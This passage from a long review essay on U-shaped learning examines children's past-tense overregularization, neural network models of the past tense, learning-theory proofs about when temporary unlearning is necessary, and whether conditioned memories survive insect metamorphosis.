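Another objection is that the principle predicts a sharp threshold. A rule is either productive or not, so overregularization should start suddenly, but Hoeffner found that regular marking increased gradually. The best evidence for a threshold comes from *The threshold of rule productivity in infants*, in which Shi and Emond (2023) exposed 14-month-olds to a word-order rule with exceptions. According to *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (Friedman, Harnad and Shi, 2026), the infants learned the rule from 16 sentences if 5 were exceptions but not if 6 were. This closely matches the formula's limit of 5.77 exceptions, but a learner who required about two thirds of the sentences to follow the rule would behave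 the same way. Only experiments with much larger sets of examples could distinguish the two explanations.

Repetition may matter as well, contrary to the principle. Friedman and colleagues describe an artificial-language experiment in which children aged five to seven relied on the number of different words, as Yang predicts, and another in which how often each word occurred also influenced adults. In their own experiments, they trained small language models on a word-order rule and found no significant jump in accuracy at the threshold. The models could also learn from fewer sentences when each one appeared ten times instead of four. These results count against the principle as a law for all learners, but children might still follow it.

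Yang's account of when -ed becomes productive, even if it is right, doesn't explain why a child who has stored "went" says "goed". In his model the speaker checks the exceptions first, so a stored "went" should always block the rule. To explain "goed", the model still needs occasional retrieval failures or some kind of competition.

### What recovery requires

Parents' corrections probably don't explain why the errors stop. When Abe told his father "I writed on it", his father just carried on with the conversation. Marcus and colleagues cite a study of Adam, Eve and Sarah that found no consistent difference in how adults responded to the children's correct and incorrect sentences. Another child said "holded" three times in a conversation where the adult said "held" twice.

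Under Yang's principle, children can recover from some errors because the rule itself stops being productive. For example, some children say "I said them no", by analogy with "I gave them a book". Yang counts 10 exceptions among the 40 most common verbs of this type, just under the limit of 11. Among the top 50 there are 16, above the limit of 13. A child who learns those extra verbs should abandon the general pattern and remember which verbs allow it. The -ed rule, however, stays productive, since adults still apply it to new verbs, so children have to return to "went" without losing the rule.

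In Maratsos's account, this recovery depends on hearing "went". The child can reject "goed" only by noticing that other people never say it, and if nobody used the verb in the past tense any more, the two forms would keep competing. The retrieval-failure account is more compatible with recovery without further exposure. Maratsos takes that account to imply that practice is enough, so a child who has stored "went" could make it reliable just by using it. But in Marcus and colleagues' own version, children recover because their memories of the irregular forms grow stronger as they hear those forms more often.

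Neither account claims that "went" comes back simply because time passes or the child's grammar settles down. The closest idea is that children recover the form through their own practice. The recordings can't separate the effect of practice from that of exposure, because the verbs children say most often tend to be the ones they hear most often. To separate the two, researchers would need an irregular verb that a child keeps using after everyone else has stopped.

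## Do neural networks trained on the past tense show the same drop and recovery?

Researchers know every example a neural network was trained on, which they don't know for a child, and they can change the training to see what causes a drop. Several networks have lost and regained irregular past tenses, though the number of verbs affected depends heavily on the training.

In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), Rumelhart and McClelland described the network that started this line of research. They wanted to show that a learner could behave as if it followed the -ed rule without storing the rule anywhere. They compared this to a honeycomb, whose regular structure comes from balls of wax pressing against one another rather than from a stored plan. They wanted the network to reproduce the textbook account of children's U-shaped learning.

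### The 1986 model

The network receives the sound of a verb's stem and has to produce the sound of its past tense. It has 460 input units and 460 output units, each either on or off. A separate weight connects each input unit to each output unit, with no units in between.

The network has a fixed number of units but words vary in length, so Rumelhart and McClelland coded each word as a set of overlapping triples of sounds. "Came" has three triples: start-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-end. With 35 sounds there are 35³ = 42,875 possible triples, too many for a computer of the time. Each unit therefore stands for a triple of sound properties, such as a vowel between two consonants that block the airflow through the mouth. The triple k-a-m turns on 16 of these units, and the researchers also turned on most of the closely related ones. Verbs that sound alike share many active inputs, so what the network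 learns about one affects the others.

To decide whether an output unit turns on, the network adds up the weights from all the active input units. If the sum is *n* and the unit's threshold is *θ*, it turns on with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ), where *x* = (*n* − *θ*) / *T*.

When the sum equals the threshold, the unit turns on half the time. *T* controls how random the output is. Rumelhart and McClelland note that this randomness slows learning, so the regular verbs affect the irregular ones for much longer. The length of the drop therefore depended partly on how they designed the network.

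All weights start at zero. After each verb, the learning rule compares every output unit with the correct past tense. If a unit is right, nothing changes. If it is off and should be on, the rule adds 1 to the weight from each active input and lowers the threshold by 1. If it is on and should be off, the rule does the reverse.

The training had two phases:

| Phase | Irregular verbs | Regular verbs | Presentations of each verb |
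|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most common verbs | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| The same ten and 410 more | 84 | 336 | 190 |

Rumelhart and McClelland then gave each of several possible past tenses a strength between 0 and 1, based on how well it matched the sound properties in the output. For the eight common irregular verbs, the strength of the correct form rose above 0.5 in the first phase, while that of forms like "goed" fell from about 0.2 to 0.1. After the other 410 verbs were added, the regularized forms quickly became stronger than the correct ones and stayed stronger from about the 11th presentation to the 30th. The correct forms then became the stronger ones again and kept gaining strength, and by the 200th presentation the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

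This is a macro U-shape, and a much deeper one than children show. Even Abe still used the correct form half the time in his worst month. The network's drop also affected some of the most common verbs in English, which children seldom get wrong. The published curve comes from a single run, so it doesn't show how much the drop varies between runs.

### How progress on regular verbs damages an exception

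Rumelhart and McClelland explain the drop with a smaller network that has eight inputs and eight outputs. Every input pattern has three active units: one from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 input patterns. For regular patterns, the output is the same as the input except that 7 and 8 swap, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. One pattern, 1-4-7, is an exception and stays the same.

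They first trained the network on just two patterns, the exception and 2-5-8, showing it each one 20 times. The relevant weights were then about 12 in size. Three active inputs therefore gave a sum of about 36, and with *T* set to 15 and the threshold at zero, each output unit was right about 90 per cent of the time. Then they trained the network on all 18 patterns. After ten rounds, it gave the exception the regular output. After 40, it still got units 7 and 8 wrong for the exception more than half the time. After 500, it was nearly always right.

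The weight from input 7 to output 7 shows what went wrong. The exception needs output 7 to be on, so an error on the exception raises this weight. Eight regular patterns also contain input 7 but need output 7 to be off, so an error on any of them lowers it. Each round can therefore lower the weight eight times but raise it only once. The network gets worse at the exception as a side effect of learning the regular patterns.

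The network can make up for this by strengthening the connections from inputs 1 and 4 to output 7. But other patterns, such as 1-5-7 and 2-4-7, use those connections too, so several weights have to change together before all the answers are right. The network can learn the exception once it has nearly mastered the regular patterns. The learning rule changes weights only after an error, so patterns that the network gets right no longer change the weights, while the exception, which it still gets wrong, changes them each time it appears.

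Rumelhart and McClelland point out that the network needs different weights to produce 1-4-7 alongside 17 other patterns than alongside just one, so what it learned early on doesn't carry over. Both of the first two patterns have output 7 on and output 8 off, so the network could get these units right by always turning 7 on and 8 off, without learning anything specific to 1-4-7. What it lost later was therefore partly a general response that happened to suit the exception.

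### Did the change in training cause the drop?

Two years later, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince published a long critique of the model. As *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* recounts, they argued that the U-shape appeared only because Rumelhart and McClelland had changed the training set. Irregular verbs fell from 80 to 20 per cent of the verbs in a single step. Pinker and Prince cited a survey in which the ratio of regular to irregular verbs in speech to children stayed constant, and other evidence that irregular verbs do not make up most of children's early verb vocabularies.

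Rumelhart and McClelland had acknowledged that their training exaggerated the suddenness of the change. They assumed that children hear all kinds of verbs from the start but can only learn the past tense of verbs they already know well in the present. Because children's vocabularies grow very rapidly at some point, Rumelhart and McClelland thought a fairly abrupt change was realistic. In the recordings of Adam, Sarah and Eve, irregular verbs made up less than half of each child's recorded vocabulary just before the first error, which supports Pinker and Prince on the proportions.

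Pinker and Prince also estimated that the correct past tense was the model's strongest response for only about 67 per cent of English verbs. Many of its errors were unlike children's, such as "pang" for "pinged". A network can therefore produce a U-shaped curve without learning the past tense the way a child does.

In *U-shaped learning and frequency effects in a multi-layered perceptron* (1991), Plunkett and Marchman tested whether drops still appear when the vocabulary stays the same throughout training. They used artificial verbs and a network with an extra layer of units between input and output. The verbs formed their past tenses in four ways, roughly like "go, went", "hit, hit", "ring, rang" and "walk, walked". Drops still appeared, but in single verbs at different times. Whether they appeared depended on factors such as how many verbs belonged to each type and how often each verb occurred.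 Researchers later looked for these micro U-shapes in children. However, Jackson, Constandse and Cottrell note that the network never completely mastered the past tense.

In *From rote learning to system building* (1993), Plunkett and Marchman started with a small vocabulary and expanded it gradually, as a child's might grow. This also produced U-shaped learning. A single network went from memorizing individual past tenses to treating verbs systematically, without a sudden change in its training data. Together the two studies answer the strongest version of Pinker and Prince's criticism by showing that a drop doesn't require a sudden flood of regular verbs. The criticism still applies to the original model, whose macro U-shape did depend on one.

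### A network that reorganizes itself

In *Emergent Modularity and U-Shaped Learning in a Constructivist Neural Network*, Westermann (1998) argued that a child's surroundings probably stay much the same while the child changes, so he kept the verbs constant and let the network grow. It started with direct connections from input to output and two units in a middle layer, each covering about half of all verbs. Whenever learning stalled, the program added another unit where the errors were worst. By the end of training, the network had 397 of these units.

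The training set contained 943 regular and 123 irregular verbs, which appeared in proportion to their real frequency. The network assigned each verb to one of 23 types of past tense instead of producing sounds. It got many irregular verbs right, including "saw", "told" and "said", then classified them as regular for a time before getting them right again. The overall rate of overregularization fell from 25 per cent early in training to 2.4 per cent near the end, so there was no general drop in performance. Like children, the network made far fewer errors on common verbs, with an average error rate of 0.16 per cent for the ten most common irregular verbs and 37.7 per cent for the ten rarest.

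Westermann traced the drops to a change in which part of the network handled irregular verbs. He switched off the middle layer at different points in training and tested the direct connections alone. Early on this made little difference, and the network still got about 60 per cent of irregular past tenses right. By the end of training, the direct connections alone got only 16 per cent right, while the complete network got 98 per cent, because the middle layer had taken over the irregular verbs. At first that layer had too few units, and each one covered both regular and irregular verbs, so verbs that the direct connections had once handled correctly began to come out as regular.

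This is the closest any of these models comes to a behavior surviving a reorganization. The network could still produce "told" at the end, but mostly through units that didn't exist when it first got the verb right. Most of the original trace seems to have gone, but some may remain in the direct connections. Westermann tested these without the middle layer, which their weights had adapted to working with, so the test may have missed what remained.

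He also reasoned that only the reorganization could have caused the drops, because the verbs never changed. But Plunkett and Marchman had already found drops with a fixed vocabulary in a network that didn't grow, so ordinary changes to the weights can also cause drops.

### Modern networks

Kirov and Cotterell revisited the question in 2018 with a type of network designed for machine translation. It reads the sounds of a stem in order, then produces the past tense one sound at a time. They trained it on about 3,200 verbs, presenting each verb once in each of 100 epochs. By the end, it produced the correct past tense for 99.9 per cent of the regular verbs and 97.6 per cent of the irregular verbs in its training set, a large improvement on the 1986 model. When it was given an irregular verb for the first time, it usually added -ed, as in "throwed".

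Kirov and Cotterell found no clear macro U-shape, but some individual verbs alternated between wrong and correct forms. The network produced "flied" at epoch 6, "flew" at 31, "flied" again at 40, "flew" at 56, "flied" at 62 and "flew" from epoch 70 on. "Cling" switched between "clinged" and "clung" several times before it settled. The pattern was not consistent across irregular verbs, and Kirov and Cotterell don't claim that the network learns as a child does.

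Some of these reversals may be smaller than they look. The network outputs whichever form it gives the highest probability, so if "flied" and "flew" are almost equally likely, a tiny change in the weights can switch the answer. Tracking the probability of "flew" from epoch to epoch would show whether the network had lost much of what it had learned or was giving the two forms similar probabilities. Researchers face the same kind of problem when they try to tell a real dip in a child's use of one verb from a run of chance errors.

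Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, trained networks of the same design, and one result helps explain the missing macro U-shape. After 10 epochs, the networks got only 6.5 per cent of irregular verbs right on average, so there was no early period of high accuracy to fall from. Only about 5 per cent of the verbs in that training set are irregular, and the networks learned the regular pattern very quickly and the exceptions much later.

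Corkery and colleagues mainly challenged Kirov and Cotterell's results on invented verbs. Kirov and Cotterell had compared their network's past tenses for these verbs with those of adults, and reported correlations of 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones. Corkery and colleagues trained 20 networks that differed only in their random starting weights and in which of two similar sets of verbs they learned from. The correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. This variation isn't direct evidence about drops during training, but it shows the risk of relying on one network, as both Rumelhart and McClelland and Kirov and Cotterell did. The networks also matched adults best after 10 epochs, when they still got nearly all the real irregular verbs wrong.

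In *How do we get there?*, Ma and Gao (2022) trained many small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on the past tense. The networks' fit to adults' answers on invented verbs varied greatly and was weak overall. Ma and Gao didn't look for a drop and recovery, but two of their results bear on competition between the patterns.

In one set of runs, each epoch included 129 irregular verbs and a varying number of regular ones. Accuracy on irregular verbs the network had never seen was 32 per cent with 48 regular verbs, 23 per cent with 129 and 21 per cent with 283. The test included only 20 irregular verbs, so the difference between 23 and 21 per cent means little, but the overall decline is what one would expect if regular verbs crowd out irregular patterns.

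The other result comes from networks that first labeled a verb as regular or irregular and then produced its past tense. One of them got 10 per cent of new irregular verbs right. When Ma and Gao forced it to use the correct label, this rose to 54 per cent. The network could often form the irregular past tense but used the regular pattern instead, so its errors made it look less capable than it was. These were new verbs, so the result doesn't show that a network keeps a particular form it once learned and then stopped producing. A similar test at the bottom of a drop could help show whether it does.

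### A drop when the training set never changes

It is hard to measure how far a network trained on real verbs has moved from the correct form toward the regular one. Sabatelli's wave task makes this easy because both outputs are known exactly. The regular output is sin(2π*x*), and for inputs between 0.55 and 0.70 the correct output is 0.8 higher.

The exception offset is the average height of the network's output above the wave in that band. It fell from about 0.65 to 0.43 and then recovered toward 0.8, although the training set never changed. As the offset fell, the error on the exceptions grew several times larger.

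Sabatelli then varied the share of exceptions while keeping the total at 256 examples. When exceptions made up 2.5 per cent of the data, or about six examples, the offset rose above 0.5 and then fell by about 0.5, which brought the network's answer very close to the regular one. The drop shrank steadily as exceptions became more common, and it almost disappeared when they reached 40 per cent, or about 100 examples.

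Shared weights can explain this too, although the learning rule differs from the 1986 one. Each example pushes on a weight in proportion to its current error, and the pushes add up. Suppose 218 regular examples, each with an error of 0.1, push a weight one way, and 38 exceptions, each with an error of 0.4, push it the other way. If the weight affects all of them equally, the regular examples' total push is larger, 21.8 to 15.2, so the weight moves in their direction and performance on the exceptions gets worse. Once the regular errors have shrunk to 0.02, their total push is only 4.4, and the weight moves back toward the exceptions. With only six exceptions, this reversal happens much later.

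The drop also depends on the shape of the regular curve. Sabatelli tried three more curves with the same band and shift of 0.8. Two produced a drop, and on one of those the offset fell from 0.768 to 0.412. On the third, it fell by only 0.005. Sabatelli does not establish what determines whether a drop occurs.

Part of the answer may be that an untrained network's output of roughly zero happens to be close to the exceptions, and the first stage of training keeps it close. Networks tend to learn smooth, simple patterns first, and the simplest useful approximation to the data is a straight line. The best straight line through the main training set has an offset of about 0.60 in the band, close to the peak of 0.65. With 2.5 per cent exceptions, the best line gives about 0.56, and the observed peak was a little above 0.5. For the curve with no drop, the best line runs below the regular curve in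 the band, with an offset of about −0.3, so the network has to climb from there to 0.8.

If this is right, the network started with a crude approximation that happened to be nearly right for the exceptions, replaced it with the regular curve, and then learned the exceptions for the first time. Moving the band down by 0.8 instead of up would test this. A straight line would then be on the opposite side of the regular curve from the exceptions, and the drop should disappear. Performance in the original experiment would still be U-shaped, but the good early performance would be poor evidence that the network had learned anything about the exceptions that it could lose.

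The effect of rarity doesn't carry over neatly to children either. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), a reply to claims about what linguists can learn from language models, notes that children overregularize however frequent the regular pattern is. Irregular verbs made up over a third of Adam's recorded vocabulary just before his first error, a proportion at which Sabatelli's network showed only a small drop. The comparison is loose, because a verb is very different from a point on a curve, but it suggests that children don't need an overwhelming majority of regular verbs to start saying "goed".

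### What the recovery depends on

Like Sabatelli's network, the others kept receiving the correct answers while their performance fell. The 1986 model received "went" as the answer for "go" ten times before the drop and 190 times after the other verbs were added. Westermann's network was trained on every exception in each epoch. We would therefore expect these recoveries if the networks had lost the exceptions completely and had to relearn them.

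The small eight-unit network's recovery depended on continued training on the exception, 1-4-7. If Rumelhart and McClelland had removed 1-4-7 from the training set while the network was getting it wrong, every later change to the weights would have come from an error on a regular pattern. Several of those changes would have pushed the shared weights further from the exception, and the correct answer could have returned only by accident. We can use these networks to explain how a learner loses "went" and how further examples bring it back, but their recoveries are not evidence that the form would have survived without those examples.

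## Is a temporary loss ever necessary for learning?

A learner that gives up a correct behavior and has to regain it seems to be wasting effort. The loss could be an accident of how brains and networks work, or some things might be impossible to learn without it. In *When Unlearning Helps*, Baliga, Case and colleagues (2006) studied a precise version of this question in computational learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can learn from examples. They found that the answer depends on what counts as having learned something.

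### Gold's setting

E. Mark Gold proposed the underlying model of language learning in 1967. A language is a set of sentences, often an infinite one, and a grammar is a computer program that generates all the sentences of a language and no others. The learner is an algorithm that receives the sentences of a language one at a time. They can come in any order and repeat, but each must appear eventually. The learner receives no information about which sentences are not in the language. After each sentence, it outputs a grammar as its current guess.

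Learning a single language is trivial in this model, because an algorithm could output the right grammar without processing any sentences. The learner therefore has to succeed with every language in some family. It succeeds if all its guesses are correct from some point on, but it doesn't have to detect when it has reached that point.

The family of all finite languages is easy to learn. The learner can guess that the language contains only the sentences it has received so far, and it will be right once it has received every sentence in the language. But as *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* explains, Gold proved that no algorithm can learn this family once it includes even one infinite language. A learner that guesses only the sentences it has seen will never arrive at the infinite language, but guessing more than that risks getting a finite language wrong.

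In this setting, a U-shape is a correct guess followed by an incorrect one and then another correct one. The two correct guesses can be different programs, as long as both generate the right language. U-shapes are necessary under a given definition of success if some family of languages can be learned, but only by algorithms that sometimes produce U-shapes.

### Three definitions of success

Gold's original definition of learning requires the learner to settle on one correct grammar and never change it. A more lenient definition lets the learner keep switching among a limited number of correct grammars. The most lenient one requires only that every guess is correct from some point on, even if each guess is a different grammar.

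| What the learner has to do eventually | Effect of forbidding U-shapes |
|---|---|
| Settle on one correct grammar | None |
| Name at most *b* correct grammars, where *b* is 2 or more | It can learn only the families it could learn by settling on one grammar |
| Name only correct grammars, which may keep changing | There are families it can no longer learn |

The lenient definitions make more families learnable because no algorithm can determine, for every pair of grammars, whether they generate the same language. In *On the Necessity of U-Shaped Learning*, Carlucci and Case give an example in which sentences and grammars are numbered, so a sentence's number can also identify a grammar. In each language of their family, at least one of the two lowest-numbered sentences identifies a correct grammar for that language, and no other sentence does.

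Suppose the two lowest numbers are 3 and 8. The learner can run programs 3 and 8 and name whichever has so far better matched the sentences it has received. An incorrect grammar's match stops improving at some point, while a correct grammar's match keeps improving, so the learner eventually names only correct grammars. If both are correct, it may switch between them forever. No algorithm can learn this family by settling on one grammar.

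This method can easily produce a U-shape. Suppose only grammar 3 is correct, and the learner names it first. The learner then receives sentence 20, which program 8 has already generated but program 3 hasn't. It switches to grammar 8, then returns to grammar 3 once program 3 has generated the sentence too.

Carlucci, Case and colleagues proved in *Non U-Shaped Vacillatory and Team Learning* that if a family of languages can't be learned by settling on a single grammar, any algorithm that learns it by switching among finitely many grammars must go through a U-shape. Suppose a learner succeeds without a U-shape and names only finitely many different grammars. A second learner watches it and always names the grammar that the first learner most recently named for the first time. New grammars stop appearing at some point, so the second learner settles on one. This grammar is correct, because the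 first learner never makes an incorrect guess after a correct one. The second learner has therefore learned the same family by settling on a single grammar.

### How a learner can avoid the drop

Baliga and colleagues proved that a learner that has to settle on one grammar never needs a U-shape. Their proof takes any successful learner and changes its guesses. In the main case, the new learner replaces each grammar with a program that generates the same sentences while checking whether any further sentences from that language could make the original learner change its mind. If the program finds such sentences, it starts generating every possible sentence, which makes it incorrect for every language in the family. (If the family includes the language of all possible sentences, the proof uses other incorrect guesses.)

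The new learner therefore guesses incorrectly from the start where the original learner might have guessed correctly and then abandoned the guess. It avoids the drop by giving up the early success, and it doesn't necessarily reach lasting success any sooner. Similarly, a child could avoid losing "went" by not saying it correctly at first.

A stricter rule would forbid the learner to return to any abandoned guess, right or wrong. Baliga and colleagues found that this does reduce what it can learn, even when it has to settle on one grammar, but that allowing a single return to each abandoned guess removes the disadvantage. Jain and Stephan (2005), in *Some Recent Results in U-Shaped Learning*, conclude that returning to wrong guesses matters more than returning to correct ones, both for learners that settle on one grammar and for those that switch among finitely many. But for learners that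 identify algebraic structures instead of languages, *Classifying different criteria for learning algebraic structures* (2024) proves that the two rules are equivalent.

### A family that forces a drop

A proof published by Mark Fulk, Sanjay Jain and Daniel Osherson in 1994 implies that U-shapes are necessary under the most lenient definition. Carlucci and colleagues later constructed a family that also shows this. Its sentences are divided into separate infinite batches, and the sentences in each batch are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Every sentence has a label that identifies its batch and two programs.

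For each batch, the family includes the language consisting of the whole batch. For some batches, it also includes two other languages. The first program generates a finite one, and the second generates a larger one that contains it. After one sentence the learner knows the label, so it has only three grammars to choose from. It can again name whichever best matches the sentences seen so far, and it will eventually be right.

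Now take any algorithm that learns this family and show it the sentences of a batch in order. They might be the start of the whole batch, so at some point it has to guess a language that includes sentences it hasn't seen. Suppose that after sentences 0, 1 and 2 it guesses the language "0 to 9". The proof chooses a batch whose first program generates exactly 0 to 2 and whose second generates exactly 0 to 9. Such programs exist because they can simulate the learner and find out where it makes this guess. Both languages are then in the family, and the learner is in trouble:

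| Sentences shown | Learner's guess | Correct if the language is 0 to 9? |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0 to 9 | Yes |
| 0, 1, 2 repeated many times | Eventually 0 to 2 | No |
| 3 to 9 as well | Eventually 0 to 9 | Yes |

The learner has to change its guess in the second row because the language may be 0 to 2, and it would fail on that language if it never changed. It then has to change back when the other sentences arrive. A more cautious learner that guessed only the sentences it had seen would avoid this reversal, but it would never learn every language in the batch.

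Carlucci and colleagues also found an unexpected difference between two grammars and three. If an algorithm can learn a family by switching between at most two correct grammars, another algorithm can learn it without U-shapes, as long as its grammars may keep changing. This is not always possible with three grammars, as the family of batches shows. Carlucci and Case say it is hard to judge whether the difference matters for human learning.

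### Learners with limited memory

Unlike people, the learners described so far can look back at every sentence they have received, so several papers study learners with limited memory. These learners must settle on one grammar, which a learner with full memory can always do without a U-shape.

An iterative learner bases each new guess only on its last guess and the current sentence. John Case and Samuel Moelius proved in *U-Shaped, Iterative, and Iterative-with-Counter Learning* that it doesn't need U-shapes either. Another kind of learner has no access to its last guess but has a small memory with a fixed number of states. Carlucci and Case report that with two states, enough to store the answer to one yes-or-no question, forbidding U-shapes doesn't reduce what this learner can learn. With three states, it can learn some families only through U-shapes, and no larger fixed number of states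 removes that need. But if the number of states must be finite but has no limit set in advance, the learner can learn exactly what an iterative learner can, and U-shapes are again unnecessary.

*Solutions to Open Questions for Non-U-Shaped Learning with Memory Limitations* (Case and Kötzing, 2010) studies learners that have no memory but can ask whether particular sentences have appeared before. Such a learner can master certain families of languages with one question per step if it may go through U-shapes, but no fixed number of questions per step is enough if it may not.

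Less memory therefore doesn't simply make U-shapes more necessary, so it's hard to predict anything about people from these results. People probably remember their previous guess and some of the sentences they have heard. Carlucci and Case left open whether an iterative learner that can also store a fixed number of sentences needs U-shapes. They conjecture that it does, at least once it can store more than a few.

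### From ideal learners to children and networks

Carlucci and Case suggest that people may go through U-shapes because they couldn't otherwise learn what they need to. The theorems are weak support for this. In the theorems, a U-shape is necessary if every successful learner goes through one for at least one language in the family and one order of its sentences, even if the learner never goes through one in any other case. In the proof above, someone has to repeat three sentences until the learner changes its mind, and children don't hear anything like that. The theorems therefore can't be used to estimate how often children or trained networks go through a U-shape.

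The families are also artificial. Many of the proofs rely on languages whose sentences contain information about their own grammars, as the labels do here. Case has proposed that wherever such a self-referential example exists, there are natural examples too. Carlucci and Case support this with an analogy to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which showed that some mathematical statements can be neither proved nor disproved from a given set of axioms. Gödel's own examples were self-referential, and mathematicians took more than forty years to find natural ones. The analogy is a reason to keep looking, but Carlucci and Case acknowledge that finding a natural family that requires U-shapes remains a challenge.

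A child's drop also looks different from the one in the theory. In Gold's setting, a grammar is either right or wrong as a whole, and the learner has only one at a time. A two-year-old who says "went" but also "Yesterday I walk" hasn't yet found a correct grammar of English, so the first phase of the theoretical U-shape is missing. Carlucci and Case argue that a child might reach a correct grammar early, but recordings of children's speech make this hard to believe. The order also differs, because the learner in the proof goes from a broad guess to a short list of sentences and back, while the child starts with remembered forms and then applies a rule too broadly.

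The networks trained on the past tense had an easier task than these ideal learners, because each had to learn only one set of verbs, rather than every language in a family. In Gold's setting, learning a single language never requires a U-shape. The drops in the networks' performance must therefore have come from how they learned, including their shared weights and the order of training.

Even where a U-shape is necessary, it isn't evidence that the learner kept any part of its earlier correct grammar during the drop. A learner that remembers every sentence it has received can work out a correct grammar again from those sentences, and the new grammar may have nothing in common with the one it abandoned. In the example with the batches, the learner returns to the correct guess only because it receives new sentences.

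Whether people need U-shaped learning is partly an empirical question. Baliga and colleagues suggest that a single bright child who showed no U-shape in any area would be evidence that people don't need it. Some children in Marcus and colleagues' study made no recorded past-tense errors, but this doesn't answer the question because their performance may have dropped temporarily in other areas.

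## Do conditioned memories survive metamorphosis in insects and amphibians?

The children and networks described so far kept receiving correct examples while their performance fell, so they could have lost what they knew and learned it again. Insects allow a stricter test because an experimenter can train a caterpillar, give it no more training during the several weeks it takes to become a moth, and then test the moth. Anatomists can also observe how much the insect's brain changes.

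Moths, flies, beetles and wasps go through complete metamorphosis. The larva (a caterpillar, maggot or grub) feeds and grows, then becomes a pupa, and the adult that emerges has a very different body. Grasshoppers and crickets instead hatch as small wingless versions of the adult, with nearly all of the adult's neurons already in place.

### What happens to a fly's mushroom body

Truman, Price and colleagues (2023) explain in *Metamorphosis of memory circuits in Drosophila* that most of a fruit fly larva's neurons survive metamorphosis. Many of them withdraw their branches and grow new ones, and a much larger number of new neurons join them. For the brain, at least in fruit flies, this contradicts the common belief that a caterpillar dissolves in the pupa and the adult forms from scratch. Thum and Gerber (2023), in *The making of a maggot brain*, estimate that the larva has about a tenth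 as many working neurons as the adult.

Truman and colleagues studied the mushroom body, where flies store associations between odors and outcomes. Its core consists of Kenyon cells, which carry information about odors. The larva has hundreds of them and the adult has thousands. Their long fibers run through structures called lobes, and two other kinds of neuron divide these fibers into compartments. In each compartment, an input neuron signals reward or punishment, usually by releasing dopamine, and an output neuron promotes either approach or avoidance.

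When a shock accompanies an odor, the dopamine changes the connections between the Kenyon cells that respond to the odor and the output neuron in that compartment. If the output neuron promotes approach, its input from those Kenyon cells gets weaker, so the fly is more likely to avoid the odor next time. This memory could survive metamorphosis most simply if the same input and output neurons stayed together in the same compartment.

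Truman and colleagues used genetic tools that label a particular neuron in the larva and keep it labeled in the adult. They traced 28 of the 32 types of input and output neuron that define the larva's compartments.

| Cells | Role in the larva | What happens in the pupa |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyon cells | Carry information about odors | They survive but lose many of their branches and regrow them differently; new types of Kenyon cell join them |
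| Input neurons | Signal reward or punishment | Four die, and about 150 new ones take over from them; of the rest, some stay in the mushroom body and others join different circuits |
| Output neurons | Promote approach or avoidance | None of the 14 types they traced dies, but several leave the mushroom body |

The larval Kenyon cells begin to lose branches within 4 hours of the start of the pupal stage and finish losing them by about 18 hours. New branches start to grow by 24 hours and are complete by 48. Some neurons end up in different parts of the brain. Two of the input neurons grow out to the optic lobes, which process vision, and two output neurons join a region involved in navigation.

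Even neurons that stay in the mushroom body connect to different neurons after metamorphosis. In the larva, an input neuron called DAN-d1 signals punishment to an output neuron called MBON-d1. Both survive, but in the adult MBON-d1 gets its punishment signal from another input neuron, DAN-c1, while DAN-d1 is paired with an output neuron that forms only after the larva hatches. Stimulating DAN-d1 in the presence of an odor teaches a larva to avoid that odor for a short time, while stimulating DAN-c1 does not. In the adult, DAN-c1 can teach this avoidance instead.

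As a result, no pair of input and output neurons in the lobes stays together from larva to adult. Pairs persist only in the calyx, where the Kenyon cells receive their odor signals. Connections among the output neurons are also mostly new. Among seven output neurons that work in both stages, 42 connections are possible. The larva has 7 of them and the adult has 13, with 3 in common. If the two sets were unrelated, we would expect about 2 in common (42 × 7/42 × 13/42), so the adult keeps hardly more of these larval connections than chance would produce.

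Thum and Gerber conclude that metamorphosis seems to wipe out larval memories, or at least reconfigure them massively. Truman and colleagues are more cautious, saying that they found no simple anatomical basis for a surviving memory but that a more complex pathway could still carry one. They also warn against applying the result to moths and beetles, which spend longer in the egg and hatch with a more complex nervous system. More of their mushroom body neurons could therefore keep the same role throughout life.

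### Memory or chemical residue?

An adult insect can respond to an odor from its larval food without remembering it. In 1985, the entomologist Sarah Corbet proposed the chemical legacy hypothesis, which holds that traces of chemicals from the larva's surroundings might remain in or on the insect and affect the adult's senses as it emerges. Such traces, instead of memory, could explain the results of a 1939 experiment in which W. H. Thorpe raised fruit fly larvae on food containing peppermint oil and found that the adults were attracted to peppermint. Thorpe washed the larvae and pupae, but some of the oil might have remained.

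*Preimaginal conditioning in Drosophila revisited* (Barron and Corbet) reports a test of whether fruit flies retain what they learn about menthol as larvae. It found no sign that they did, but menthol left over from the larval food affected the adults. *Retention of Memory through Metamorphosis* (Blackiston, Casey and Weiss, 2008) describes the main evidence for this. Flies raised on menthol were attracted to it as adults, but not if the experimenters washed the pupal cases. Putting menthol on the pupal cases of flies that had never encountered it made the adults more attracted to it.

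An odor that lingers in a rearing box could affect pupae and look like a memory from larval life. Washing the pupae doesn't rule this out, because chemicals can remain inside them and they may already have sensed the odor. In *Pupal and Adult Experience Affect Adult Response to Food Odour Components*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) exposed 100 butterfly pupae to alpha-pinene, a floral odor, for six hours a day over five days, then washed them in water and a solvent. The newly emerged adults visited flowers with this odor more often than butterflies from unexposed pupae did (p = 0.04). They had not been exposed to the odor as larvae in the experiment, so it must have acted during the pupal stage.

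Training with electric shocks removes much of this problem. The larvae encounter the odor only briefly, and a comparison group can receive the same odor without the shock. Both groups should carry the same residue, so residue alone can't explain why only the shocked group avoids the odor later.

### Moths that were trained as caterpillars

Blackiston and colleagues used this method with the tobacco hornworm, a large moth whose caterpillars pass through five stages, called instars, before they pupate. The researchers put caterpillars in a chamber and let in the smell of ethyl acetate, a fruity-smelling solvent. After 10 seconds of odor alone, the caterpillars received an electric shock together with the odor for another 10 seconds. The researchers repeated this for a total of eight sessions in one day, with an hour between sessions.

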